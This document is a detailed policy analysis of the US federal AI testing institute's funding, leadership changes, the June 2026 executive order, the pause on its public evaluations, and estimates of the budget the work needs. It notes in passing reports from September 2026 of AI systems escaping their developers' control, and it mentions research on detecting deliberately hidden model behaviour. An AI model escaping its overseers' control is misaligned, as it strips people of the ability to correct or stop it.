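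The Senate committee released its draft much later, on 12 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year. The draft provides $81.06 billion for all the agencies it covers, about $3.7 billion more than the House bill. The committee supports AI research at NIST and two other agencies in general terms in the opening summary of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. When the draft came out, the committee had not scheduled a vote on it, and the full House had not passed its own bill, as Smith (2026) reported in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*.

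NIST has been working under a continuing resolution that runs until 11 December 2026. On 8 December the appropriations committees released a second one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which would extend the stopgap funding to 19 March 2027. The package includes full-year funding for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the Commerce Department.

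If Congress passes the extension, NIST will go almost half the fiscal year without a new budget. At the FY2026 rate, the institute would have about $5 million to spend by 19 March. NIST would normally have to wait for a full-year act before using the requested increase to fill the 34 new posts. Even if Congress then approved all $27 million, NIST would have about six months of the fiscal year left to begin hiring.

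### What NIST has actually spent

The institute's spending is not public, although budget requests and funding limits are. The closest public figure covers all of NIST's AI work. In FY2025, NIST had $51 million for AI and obligated $38.2 million (75%), meaning it legally committed that sum by employing staff, signing contracts or awarding grants.

NIST obligated a much higher share of its money in neighbouring programmes that same year, 97% for quantum and 98% for biotechnology. The full-year continuing resolution did not pass until March 2025, which would have delayed contracts and grants, but it affected all three programmes. Something particular to AI must have held back the spending, and NIST does not say what.

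The unspent AI money, nearly $13 million, was more than the institute's usual limit for a year. Congress lets NIST keep its research money until it is spent, so the money was not lost. NIST planned to obligate $70 million for AI in FY2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation. Nobody outside the government can tell how much of the delayed spending, or of the planned catch-up, involved the institute.

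An opponent of a larger budget could cite these figures to argue that NIST should spend its existing AI money before asking for more. A supporter could reply that one disrupted year is a poor guide to what the institute needs, especially since its staff and leadership were changing. Settling the point would require figures for the institute's own obligations in each year.

NIST should have figures for the institute's planned and actual spending. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress required agencies to submit spending plans within 45 days of the FY2026 act, which gave NIST until about 9 March 2026. A detailed enough plan would show how much NIST intended to give the institute, and NIST's accounting records would show how much the institute used, but agencies do not routinely publish either.

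## How has the executive branch treated the institute since 2025?

The Trump administration has kept the US institute open and given it more work. It has also removed one director within days and lost another within months. According to unnamed officials, it told the institute in June 2026 to pause its public reports. The administration has explained some of its decisions, such as renaming the institute in 2025, but only anonymous sources have explained others.

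### Departures in early 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the Biden order that the Commerce Department had set up the institute to support. Three days later, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. Neither of Trump's orders mentioned the institute, which could continue under NIST's general powers even without the Biden order.

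Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) noted that a few days later the administration left the institute out of its delegation to an international AI summit in Paris. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Three months earlier, the institute had hosted the first meeting of the international network of institutes.

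The administration was also shrinking the whole civil service. It offered employees paid resignation, froze hiring, and told agencies to dismiss staff on probation, who are mostly recent hires with few protections. News outlets reported in February that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people, but in March it reportedly dismissed only about 70. The institute was more exposed than NIST's older laboratories because it was little more than a year old and had few long-serving staff. NIST has not published how many of the employees it lost worked at the institute. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) mentions "significant changes" there early in Trump's term. Officially, the cuts were meant to shrink the government as a whole, not AI testing in particular.

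### Why the administration changed the name

Two unnamed sources told Axios in late May 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Five days after that report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Lutnick's stated reason, quoted in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise" of national security. The complaint was odd because the institute had never been able to regulate anyone. Lutnick wanted the testing to continue. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he had spoken at an awards ceremony a week earlier about a place where people could ask whether someone had checked a model, and added that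 "we're not going to regulate it".

Under its new name, the institute would keep most of its duties, including evaluating models, developing good practice and dealing with industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission", as MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The group had a reason to stress continuity because it wanted the institute to survive, but the Commerce Department's list of tasks largely supports its claim.

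Some of the tasks did reflect the new administration's priorities. The institute was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to look for hidden functions and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Under Biden, the institute had also named risks to individual rights among its concerns.

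The institute's renaming in autumn 2026 followed from Trump's "Super Intelligence" order of 29 September. The day after he signed it, NIST revised its 2017 topic page on AI, which is now titled *Super intelligence*. The administration does not appear to have given any reason specific to the institute. The duties listed on the institute's NIST page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

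### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Its authors expected a good deal from a body that the administration had seemed ready to gut five months before. They asked the institute, alone or with other agencies, to:

- test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, in partnership with the developers
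- assess whether adversaries' AI systems could bring security weaknesses or foreign influence into American infrastructure and the wider economy
- study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and publish the results where appropriate
- publish guidelines to help federal agencies test the AI systems they use, and hold meetings at least twice a year on how to build evaluations
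- support research, led by the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, on how models work internally and how to control them
- work with industry to make AI failures part of standard plans for responding to emergencies.

The institute acted quickly on the Chinese models, publishing its first DeepSeek evaluation within ten weeks. Emergency planning took longer. In May 2026, ten months after the plan, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST employees, was still "sketching the problem space". NIST has since published, under the institute's newest name, key practices for responding to incidents during model training and testing.

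The White House also told agencies, and the institute by name, to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. But the government-wide hiring freeze was still in force and lasted until October 2025. Until then, managers who wanted to hire had to obtain an exception, which the freeze allowed for national security and some other reasons.

### Two directors in one spring

In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at the AI company Anthropic, became the institute's director. The administration reportedly pushed Burns out after four days. Zhang (张), in the Chinese news report *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, writes that the Washington Post's unnamed sources attributed the removal to Burns's earlier job at Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration.

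The administration then chose Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Under Fall, the institute announced on 5 May that Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind had agreed to let it test models before release. The Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* reports, citing Politico, that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to suit the new administration's directives. The institute therefore had agreements with five leading American developers, up from two.

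Fall resigned in July, three months after taking the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Neither he nor the government gave a reason at the time. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and was still doing both jobs in November. Fall joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, in October (CSIS, 2026).

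### The order of 2 June 2026

While Fall was director, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the security risks of advanced AI. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the order and a national security memorandum of 6 June as a turn to caution, after a year in which the administration had placed relatively few limits on developers. However, the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation".

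The order set up a three-step procedure. First, agencies had until 1 August to develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Second, the developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Third, the developer gives selected partners early access so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure before the general release. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft in May had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

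Developers can decline to take part. The White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Lawyers at Ropes & Gray were less sure how optional the scheme would feel in practice. Their *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form, but with substantial new institutions behind it. The firm also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, which overlooks the agreements the institute had announced four weeks earlier.

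Trump's AI order puts the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of the classified benchmarks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists NIST among the agencies with work to do, and BGR notes that the final version added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the others must consult. The institute kept a role, but far more secretive and far better funded agencies took the lead on cyberattacks, one of its main subjects.

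One argument for this arrangement is that the NSA knows how foreign governments attack networks and can build tests from material that NIST's staff may never see. NIST's list of duties also gives the institute the lead only on "unclassified evaluations". But the same model may now go through two sets of government tests on similar abilities, and the public will probably see the results of at most one.

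### The end of published evaluations

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The first public objection from Congress in this account came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina. On 26 June he wrote to two White House officials: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. He asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and asked that the agency and the institute work together. Budd argued that open findings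 help other researchers, and that the institute's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese products.

The institute still published two reports on Chinese models during the pause. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the institute's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and on 23 July the American and British institutes published their joint findings on Kimi K3. The administration has not said whether officials exempted foreign models from the pause or approved these two reports individually.

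No later evaluation by the institute appears to be public. ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November it described the institute as having stopped publishing its research. That description is slightly too broad, because the institute released its draft guidelines on uplift later that month. The institute has stopped publishing findings about particular models, which are the part of its work that buyers of AI systems and the institute's critics can most easily use.

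The halt can be defended for some results, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same, and developers may need time to fix a weakness before others learn of it. But these concerns justify delaying a report or removing details from it, not going months without publishing any evaluation. The UK institute has published its findings on two OpenAI models and left out what it considered dangerous.

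### The September pact and the White House

In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and to do "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reported that by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The institute could do some of the monitoring because it already has testing agreements with several of these companies, but those agreements cover access to models, and the companies' promises may also concern their internal conduct.

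The administration meanwhile drew the institute closer to the White House. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior institute officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, the two men Budd had written to. An unnamed White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders should be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. An unnamed senior Commerce official told the site that six months earlier Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute.

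Each official's account makes their own side look good. In one, the White House stepped in because Commerce had coordinated badly, and in the other, Commerce had asked for the help. Both could be true, and a request from Commerce in April would fit the trouble over Burns that month.

In a further Associated Press report, carried by ABC News on 8 November, two former government officials said the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two knew of the continuing discussions and withheld their names to protect current staff. People inside the White House and outside government therefore agree that the institute's staff now answer more directly to the president's advisers. The institute is still officially part of NIST, and their accounts don't establish how formal the new arrangement is or whether it covers three people or all the staff.

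Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, expressed hope to the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy in this field. The administration's conduct gives the critics some grounds for concern. Officials reportedly removed a director because of the director's former employer and stopped the institute's reports, and the companies it tests have a lot of money at stake. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

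The institute was never very independent, however. It has always worked under a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss, and Lutnick's statement on DeepSeek showed that a secretary could give its results a political slant without the White House. The reported pause in June also came before the October move. Closer supervision would make interference easier, but no public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding.

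Others expect the institute to gain prominence and perhaps money. It had played little part when the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June. Zhang reports, citing CNBC, that Gold Eagle, a White House programme announced in July to coordinate information about software flaws, named the institute's parent department but not the institute itself. A director who works beside the president's advisers might hear of such plans in time to contribute.

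The prediction that the new arrangement will bring in money is harder to support. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the institute before the October move, so that request isn't evidence for it, and Congress would still have to provide the money. The president's FY2028 budget request, due in early 2027, will be a better indication. The administration could answer the critics sooner by letting the institute publish an unfavourable evaluation of an American model.

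### Duties with and without money

A president can assign work to an agency by executive order but cannot appropriate money for it. The institute's recent duties came from several sources, and most had no dedicated funding.

| Duty | Origin | Money for it |
|---|---|---|
| Main contact for industry, assessment of adversaries' systems, resistance to foreign rules | Commerce Department, June 2025 | None |
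| Tests for national security risks, guidelines, meetings, incident planning | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None in the plan |
| Tests for three more American developers | Institute's agreements, May 2026 | None announced |
| Contribution to the new testing procedure | President's order, June 2026 | None |
| Faster model tests and more published evaluations | NIST's FY2027 request | $16 million more requested, not yet provided |

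Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in FY2026, and NIST could use it for any of the existing duties. But the limit was the same as in FY2024, when the institute only had to establish itself. Each new duty therefore competed with the earlier ones for the same staff.

The FY2027 request would pay for much of the testing in the Action Plan, but it is not clear that it would pay for the meetings, the incident planning or the work on foreign regulation. NIST drew up the request before Trump signed the June order, so it cannot include the cost of any work resulting from that order. If the halt continues, NIST will miss its 2027 target for published evaluations however much Congress provides.

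### How vacancies limit the work

NIST left a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in FY2025. Agencies commit money by hiring staff or signing contracts, so the hiring freeze may have played a role, but it cannot be the only cause because it applied to NIST's other programmes too. The loss of the institute's director and other staff may be part of the explanation, though NIST has not said so.

NIST's latest request implies a cost of about $200,000 per person a year. At that rate, the institute's $10 million would pay for around 50 people and leave nothing for computing. An institute that small cannot easily spare three senior officials, even if they continue to work on AI testing from the White House. They may be the people who know a developer's staff well enough to obtain a version of a model without safeguards, or who can judge whether a surprising result is an error.

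The lack of a permanent director also matters because the director negotiates with developers, recruits senior researchers and argues for the institute's share of NIST's money. Raman can do all of this as acting head, but he also runs the laboratories that would lose money if the institute gained it. Candidates for the permanent job will know that one recent director lasted four days and the next lasted three months. If former employees of AI companies also believe that their past work could count against them, the institute will have trouble recruiting from the group with the most experience testing frontier models.

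CISA, one of the agencies in charge of the June order's classified tests, has the same problem on a larger scale. Nearly 1,000 of its employees, almost a third of the workforce, have left or lost their jobs since Trump took office. Its acting director planned to hire about 300 people to fill some of the gaps, but new recruits do not bring the knowledge of those who left, even when there is money to pay them. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that in August 2026 several House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the damage. They complained that little was known about how CISA had replaced the lost knowledge.

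Unspent research money at NIST remains available in later years. But if a developer offers the institute a few days to test a new model before its release and nobody is free to do it, a larger budget the following year cannot restore that chance.

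## How large a budget does the work need?

Two published estimates of what the US institute needs range from $26 million a year for a basic service to $155 million for a larger body with emergency duties and its own secure computers. The institute's current budget of $10 million is well below both figures. The exact need is still uncertain. Representative Jay Obernolte withdrew an amendment for $100 million in 2026 because, FedScoop reports, he thought it was too early to know what the institute would require.

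### What other governments spend

Few governments publish a yearly budget for their institute. Araujo and colleagues collected figures for the EU, Canada and Singapore in October 2024, but found the Japanese and French budgets unclear. South Korea opened its institute a month after their survey. The British figures in the table are from 2025 and 2026.

| Body | Money | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
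| US institute | Up to $10 million | One year | Staff, contracts and computing; NIST has a separate account for buildings |
| UK institute | £240 million | Probably four years from April 2026 | Testing, research and grants; national supercomputers have their own funding |
| UK institute, extra money | £120 million | Not stated | Testing, research and technical standards |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Set-up | Regulation as well as testing |
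| Canada's institute | C$50 million | Five years | Testing and research |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | $37 million | Set-up, in 2022 | Research that began before the centre became an AI safety institute |
| Japan, France, South Korea | No clear figure | n/a | n/a |

Araujo and colleagues do not break down the European, Canadian and Singaporean figures into spending on computing, grants and buildings. The EU figure is especially hard to compare because the AI Office also enforces a law.

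Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (Barker, 2025) reports that the UK institute will get £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan from 2026-27 to 2029-30. Spread evenly over those four years, the institute's share is £60 million a year.

The annual budget could be higher. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, set day-to-day budgets for only three of those years, and capital budgets for all four. If the whole sum were day-to-day money, it would cover three years and give the institute £80 million a year. The sum more likely covers four years, because Britain counts most research spending as capital. The science department, which housed the institute, had £15.9 billion for 2026-27, of which £15.1 billion was capital.

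In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no time period for the money. If it covers the three years from April 2027, the institute's yearly budget will rise to about £100 million.

Not all of the £60 million pays for tests. AISI lists more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers among its activities. One scheme, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, offers up to £200,000 per project from a fund of £5 million. The £60 million also leaves out some testing costs, because the British government promised the institute priority access to national supercomputers in 2023 and pays for those from other budgets.

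A multiyear funding settlement lets managers promise recruits a job beyond the next budget, which they cannot do under the American institute's yearly limit. But such a settlement does not guarantee stability. In July 2026 a new British government decided to disband the science department. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, the time it takes to produce three generations of frontier models. He asked for reassurance that the British institute could keep its momentum.

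The difference in staff between the UK and US institutes is at least as large as the difference in money. The UK institute had grown to over 100 technical staff, according to the science department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). Araujo and colleagues put the US institute's staff at around a dozen in October 2024, and NIST has published no later count.

### Spending per resident

The British budget is £60 million a year, or about $80 million at an exchange rate of $1.34 to the pound. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used about that rate when it converted the extra £120 million the government had announced to $161 million. The $80 million figure agrees with ABC News' report that the American budget is about one-eighth of the British one.

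Britain spends about $1.16 per resident and the United States about 3 cents, based on official mid-2024 population estimates of 69.3 million and 340.1 million. The $27 million that the Trump administration requested for FY2027 would raise the American figure to 8 cents. If the extra British money arrives over three years, the British figure will rise to about $1.94.

An institute's total budget is a better guide to what it can do than spending per resident, because a test costs the same whatever the population of the country paying for it. On present budgets, Britain spends about eight times as much as the United States in total and about 40 times as much per resident, but it cannot do 40 times as much testing. If Luxembourg, with about 680,000 residents, spent $1 million a year on an institute, it would outspend Britain per resident but could employ only two or three people. Canada's institute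 has roughly US$7 million a year, less than the American one, yet Canada spends about six times as much per resident as the United States.

Even that ratio leaves out the US government's AI testing at the National Security Agency and the Energy Department's laboratories, as well as NIST's other AI research. Counting NIST's whole AI budget of $56 million would raise the American figure to 16 cents per resident, though most of that money has little to do with testing frontier models. The ratio also doesn't account for technical staff costing more in Washington than in London.

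Some comparisons make the gap between US and UK funding look larger because they use sums that cover different periods. In 2024 IAPS, a think tank that wanted more money for the US institute, noted in *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal* that the UK institute's initial £100 million was more than ten times the American $10 million. But the $10 million was for one year, and Araujo and colleagues list the £100 million as funding until 2030.

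The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that also wants a larger budget, calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of government spending to its institute as Britain does. The result depends heavily on which British total one uses. Total British public spending is roughly £1.4 trillion, and Britain's £60 million is the same share of that as $300 million is of a $7 trillion federal budget. Using only the departmental budgets in HM Treasury's plans, £678 billion for 2026-27, gives about $620 million. But those budgets exclude most pensions, benefits and debt interest, which the federal total includes, so $300 million is the fairer figure, though still far more than IFP thinks the institute needs.

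### The cost of the work

Staff are the largest expense. IFP estimates that each employee costs about $350,000 a year. It starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices and administration, a ratio taken from NIST's accounts. NIST's FY2027 request implies about $200,000 per employee, but that covers only pay and benefits.

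The cost of computing depends on the test. The UK institute's twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its simulated company network, cost a median of $168 each, or roughly $2,000 in all. Running a large open-weight model on rented chips costs more. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, cites an estimate that a government testing cluster would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, renting that many for a year would cost between $3.4 million and $13.5 million.

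AI companies may provide some computing free. OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity, which is separate from the UK institute. The British government is contributing £100 million. Such gifts reduce the cost to taxpayers, but an institute that relied on them would get part of its budget from companies whose products it tests.

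Secure facilities could cost more than everything else. The institute can run some tests on a developer's model over a network connection, but others require it to hold the model's weights and protect them from foreign intelligence services. FAS says no existing data centre is secure enough and proposes a new facility with no connection to outside networks. It estimates that its whole plan would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, at least 15 times the institute's present annual budget. To save money at first, it suggests using classified computers at the Energy Department's laboratories.

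Outside contractors supply skills that an institute needs only occasionally, as the security firm SpecterOps did for Zero Energy. IFP budgets a tenth of staff and overhead costs for contractors and grants. NIST would spend nearly a third of its requested $16 million increase on research contracts and other outside services, so IFP may have budgeted too little.

The amount of work depends on the number of models times the number of dangers each is tested for. Suppose the institute tests 20 models a year, three from each of the five American developers that have agreements with it, plus five from China. If it tests each model for five dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, it runs 100 tests a year. If each test takes four people two weeks, the institute needs about 18 people to run them all, assuming 44 working weeks a year.

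The institute also needs people to build tests. The UK institute spent five months on one test, Zero Energy. If six people took that long to build one new test for each of the five dangers every year, the work would add 12.5 person-years annually. The institute would then need about 31 technical staff and five people to support them. With computing and contractors included, the total would be about $17 million a year. If the number of models doubled, the cost would rise only to about $27 million, because the institute could use the same tests on all of them. Neither figure includes standards, research or advice to other agencies.

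The numbers in this example are invented, but they show where an institute can save money. It could run a quick check on most models and reserve the full set of tests for the few most capable ones. It could also stop building new tests, though it would learn less each year as models became too capable for the old ones.

### What four budgets could buy

The next table applies IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee to four possible budgets. It assumes that the institute spends three quarters of its money on staff and the rest on computing, contractors and equipment. It also assumes one support employee for every six technical ones, which is the most support in IFP's range of one for every six to one for every ten. Each team has eight technical employees.

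| Yearly budget | Staff | Technical staff | Left for computing, contractors and equipment | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 21 | 18 | $2.5 million | 2 |
| $20 million | 43 | 37 | $5 million | 4 |
| $50 million | 107 | 92 | $12.5 million | 11 |
| $100 million | 214 | 183 | $25 million | 22 |

With $10 million, the institute could have one team for cyberattacks and another for everything else. It could test a few important models each year, but a single urgent evaluation would take up half its technical staff. With $20 million, it could add a team for biological and chemical weapons and one for safeguards or standards.

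With a budget of $50 million, the US institute would have nearly as many technical staff as the UK institute had in early 2026. It could test American and Chinese models at the same time and keep some people on research. With $100 million, it could work on unsolved problems, such as finding behaviour that a developer or an intruder has deliberately hidden in a model. It could also rent a large computing cluster, but it would need separate funding to build the facility that FAS proposes.

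The number of people a budget can support depends heavily on the assumed cost per employee. At $500,000 each, excluding computing and contractors, a $100 million budget would support 150 people instead of 214. With computing and contractors included, the table's total is about $467,000 per employee. NIST's request is similar, at $16 million for 34 posts, or about $470,000 per post.

### The published estimates

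IFP built its estimate from the tasks that the AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had given the institute. It grouped the tasks into four areas of work, estimated the staff for each after talking to people at leading testing organizations, and compared the results with the size of bodies such as the UK institute. It then added management, overhead, contractors and computing. The total for an institute that could carry out every task is $84 million a year:

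| Part of the estimate | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Management, support, overhead, contractors and computing | $32 million |

Based on IFP's percentages, $84 million would pay for about 185 employees, and IFP's cheaper version, at $26 million, would pay for about 57. Those 57 could test new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers and write basic standards, but they would have little time for work with the intelligence agencies and none for adding AI failures to industry's emergency plans. The FY2027 request of $27 million is close to this version, but IFP points out that the administration prepared the request before the release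 of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were much better at cyberattacks than earlier models.

IFP's $84 million figure covers a particular list of duties, so someone who wanted a shorter list could accept most of IFP's reasoning and arrive at a smaller budget. Without the work on expertise, outreach and international standards, the total would fall to about $62 million if support costs shrank in proportion. IFP also assumes the same salary for every employee, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

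IFP puts the current budget at $15 million rather than $10 million because it counts half of a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund award toward FY2026. NIST lists no transfer from the fund's managers for that year, so the increase needed may be larger than IFP suggests.

FAS proposes a larger institute, with 80 to 150 technical staff and an operating budget of $67 million to $155 million a year. Besides testing models, it would warn the president directly of AI emergencies and pay for research on keeping AI systems under control. With set-up costs spread over ten years, the total would be $83 million to $183 million a year. Even before set-up costs, FAS allows at least $840,000 a year for each technical employee, much more than IFP does, partly because the FAS plan includes running the secure facility.

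The two estimates overlap between $67 million and $84 million, but the overlap is weaker evidence than it seems because both organizations favour a larger institute and both used the British one as a reference point. IFP notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter, which shows that the government could afford the sum but not that the institute needs it. The lower estimate of $26 million is easier to defend because it mainly covers duties the institute already has, and NIST arrived at nearly the same amount.

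### Can the institute hire enough people?

A larger budget would be of little use to the institute if it could not find staff. NIST left a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in FY2025, and the US institute has since lost two directors. Even a well-run organization cannot absorb an eightfold increase at once. If the institute had 25 employees and added a net 40 a year, it would take four years to reach the 185 that IFP's full version implies. At $467,000 per employee, it could use about $30 million a year after the first year of hiring, $49 million after the second and $86 million after the fourth.

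Increasing the budget as the staff grows would address this objection better than keeping it at $10 million, because NIST cannot offer permanent jobs before it has the money for them. FAS also proposes growth in stages, with full capacity after 18 months or more. Some early costs, such as building the first tests, would not recur every year. IFP suggests paying for those from a Commerce Department fund for one-time expenses, which typically has tens of millions of dollars a year.

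Pay is a harder problem, because a larger appropriation does not raise the legal limits on federal salaries. AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times the ordinary federal maximum of $195,200. NIST can pay more for a limited number of senior scientific posts, up to about $226,000 in 2025. FAS recommends retention bonuses and special authorities to hire faster. The government can also temporarily borrow experts from universities and other organizations, though IFP regards this as a stopgap.

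The institute could also use contractors to get around the pay limit, since private firms can pay their staff more than the government may. But the expertise would stay outside government, often in firms that also work for AI developers. IFP proposes a nonprofit foundation for NIST that would use private money to pay for fellowships and partnerships. A bill called the EPIC Act would create the foundation. If AI companies donated to it, the foundation would raise the same doubts about independence as free computing does.

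British experience suggests that low pay need not prevent an institute from hiring experts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an institute staffed by former employees of OpenAI and Google. Public service and early access to unreleased models may attract people whom the salary would not. But the US government reportedly dismissed a director for having worked at Anthropic, an obstacle to recruiting that the UK institute did not face. A change in how the administration treats people from AI companies might help US hiring as much as a larger budget would.

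### Could others do some of the testing?

Developers already test their own models, with more computing power and better access than any government body has. IFP accepts part of this argument and assigns few staff to measuring general abilities, such as writing software, because industry does this well. It also expects the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security to help build tests for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. The NSA will develop tests for cyberattacks under the president's June order, and British staff shared the work on Kimi K3.

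Sharing tests can keep agencies from building the same one twice, but an agency still has to pay for each test. If the Energy Department builds one with its own money, the institute's budget can be smaller, but federal spending stays the same. Developers' own tests save the government money only if officials can trust the results, which requires government staff with enough skill to check them. The institute could repeat a sample of each developer's tests, which would cost much less than repeating them all and still give developers a reason to report accurately.

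Automation could lower costs further. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy for less than half the median cost of GPT-6 Astra. AI systems can also increasingly write test programs and sort through results. But evaluators still have to review what a model did, sometimes reading hundreds of pages, to learn whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because the question was faulty.

IFP expects that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. That has already proved wrong for cyberattack tests. The UK institute built Zero Energy because its earlier tests had become too easy for models, and GPT-6.2 Astra then beat it in every run. Each run was cheap, but the institute now has to pay people to build the next test.

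## Should taxpayers fund AI testing at all?

Estimates of what the US institute needs assume both that the government should test AI models and that taxpayers should pay for it. These claims are separate, since the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs largely at the manufacturers' expense, and the government could also use tax money to hire private testers. Most arguments in the debate support one claim better than the other.

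### The case for a public tester

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. IFP points out that developers keep much of this knowledge secret from competitors, and that officials get infrequent briefings that leave critical questions unanswered. Companies share some information with the government voluntarily, but Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, expect this to be insufficient as companies have more to lose from openness.

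A developer also has a reason to play down a danger if other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose delaying a release by a month would cost a company $100 million in sales but remove a 1-in-200 chance of a cyberattack that does $40 billion of damage. The delay prevents an expected $200 million of harm, so the public would want it. But if the courts would make the company pay only a tenth of the damage, the company's expected loss from an attack is $20 million, and it does better by releasing on time.

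Anthropic (2026) accepts in its policy framework that, for its industry, "self-assessment is not enough". Companies may also gain from exaggerating what their models can do. When Anthropic published the framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using frightening scenarios as marketing. An outside test helps against either bias, but the tester only has to be independent of the developer, so a university or a private firm could qualify.

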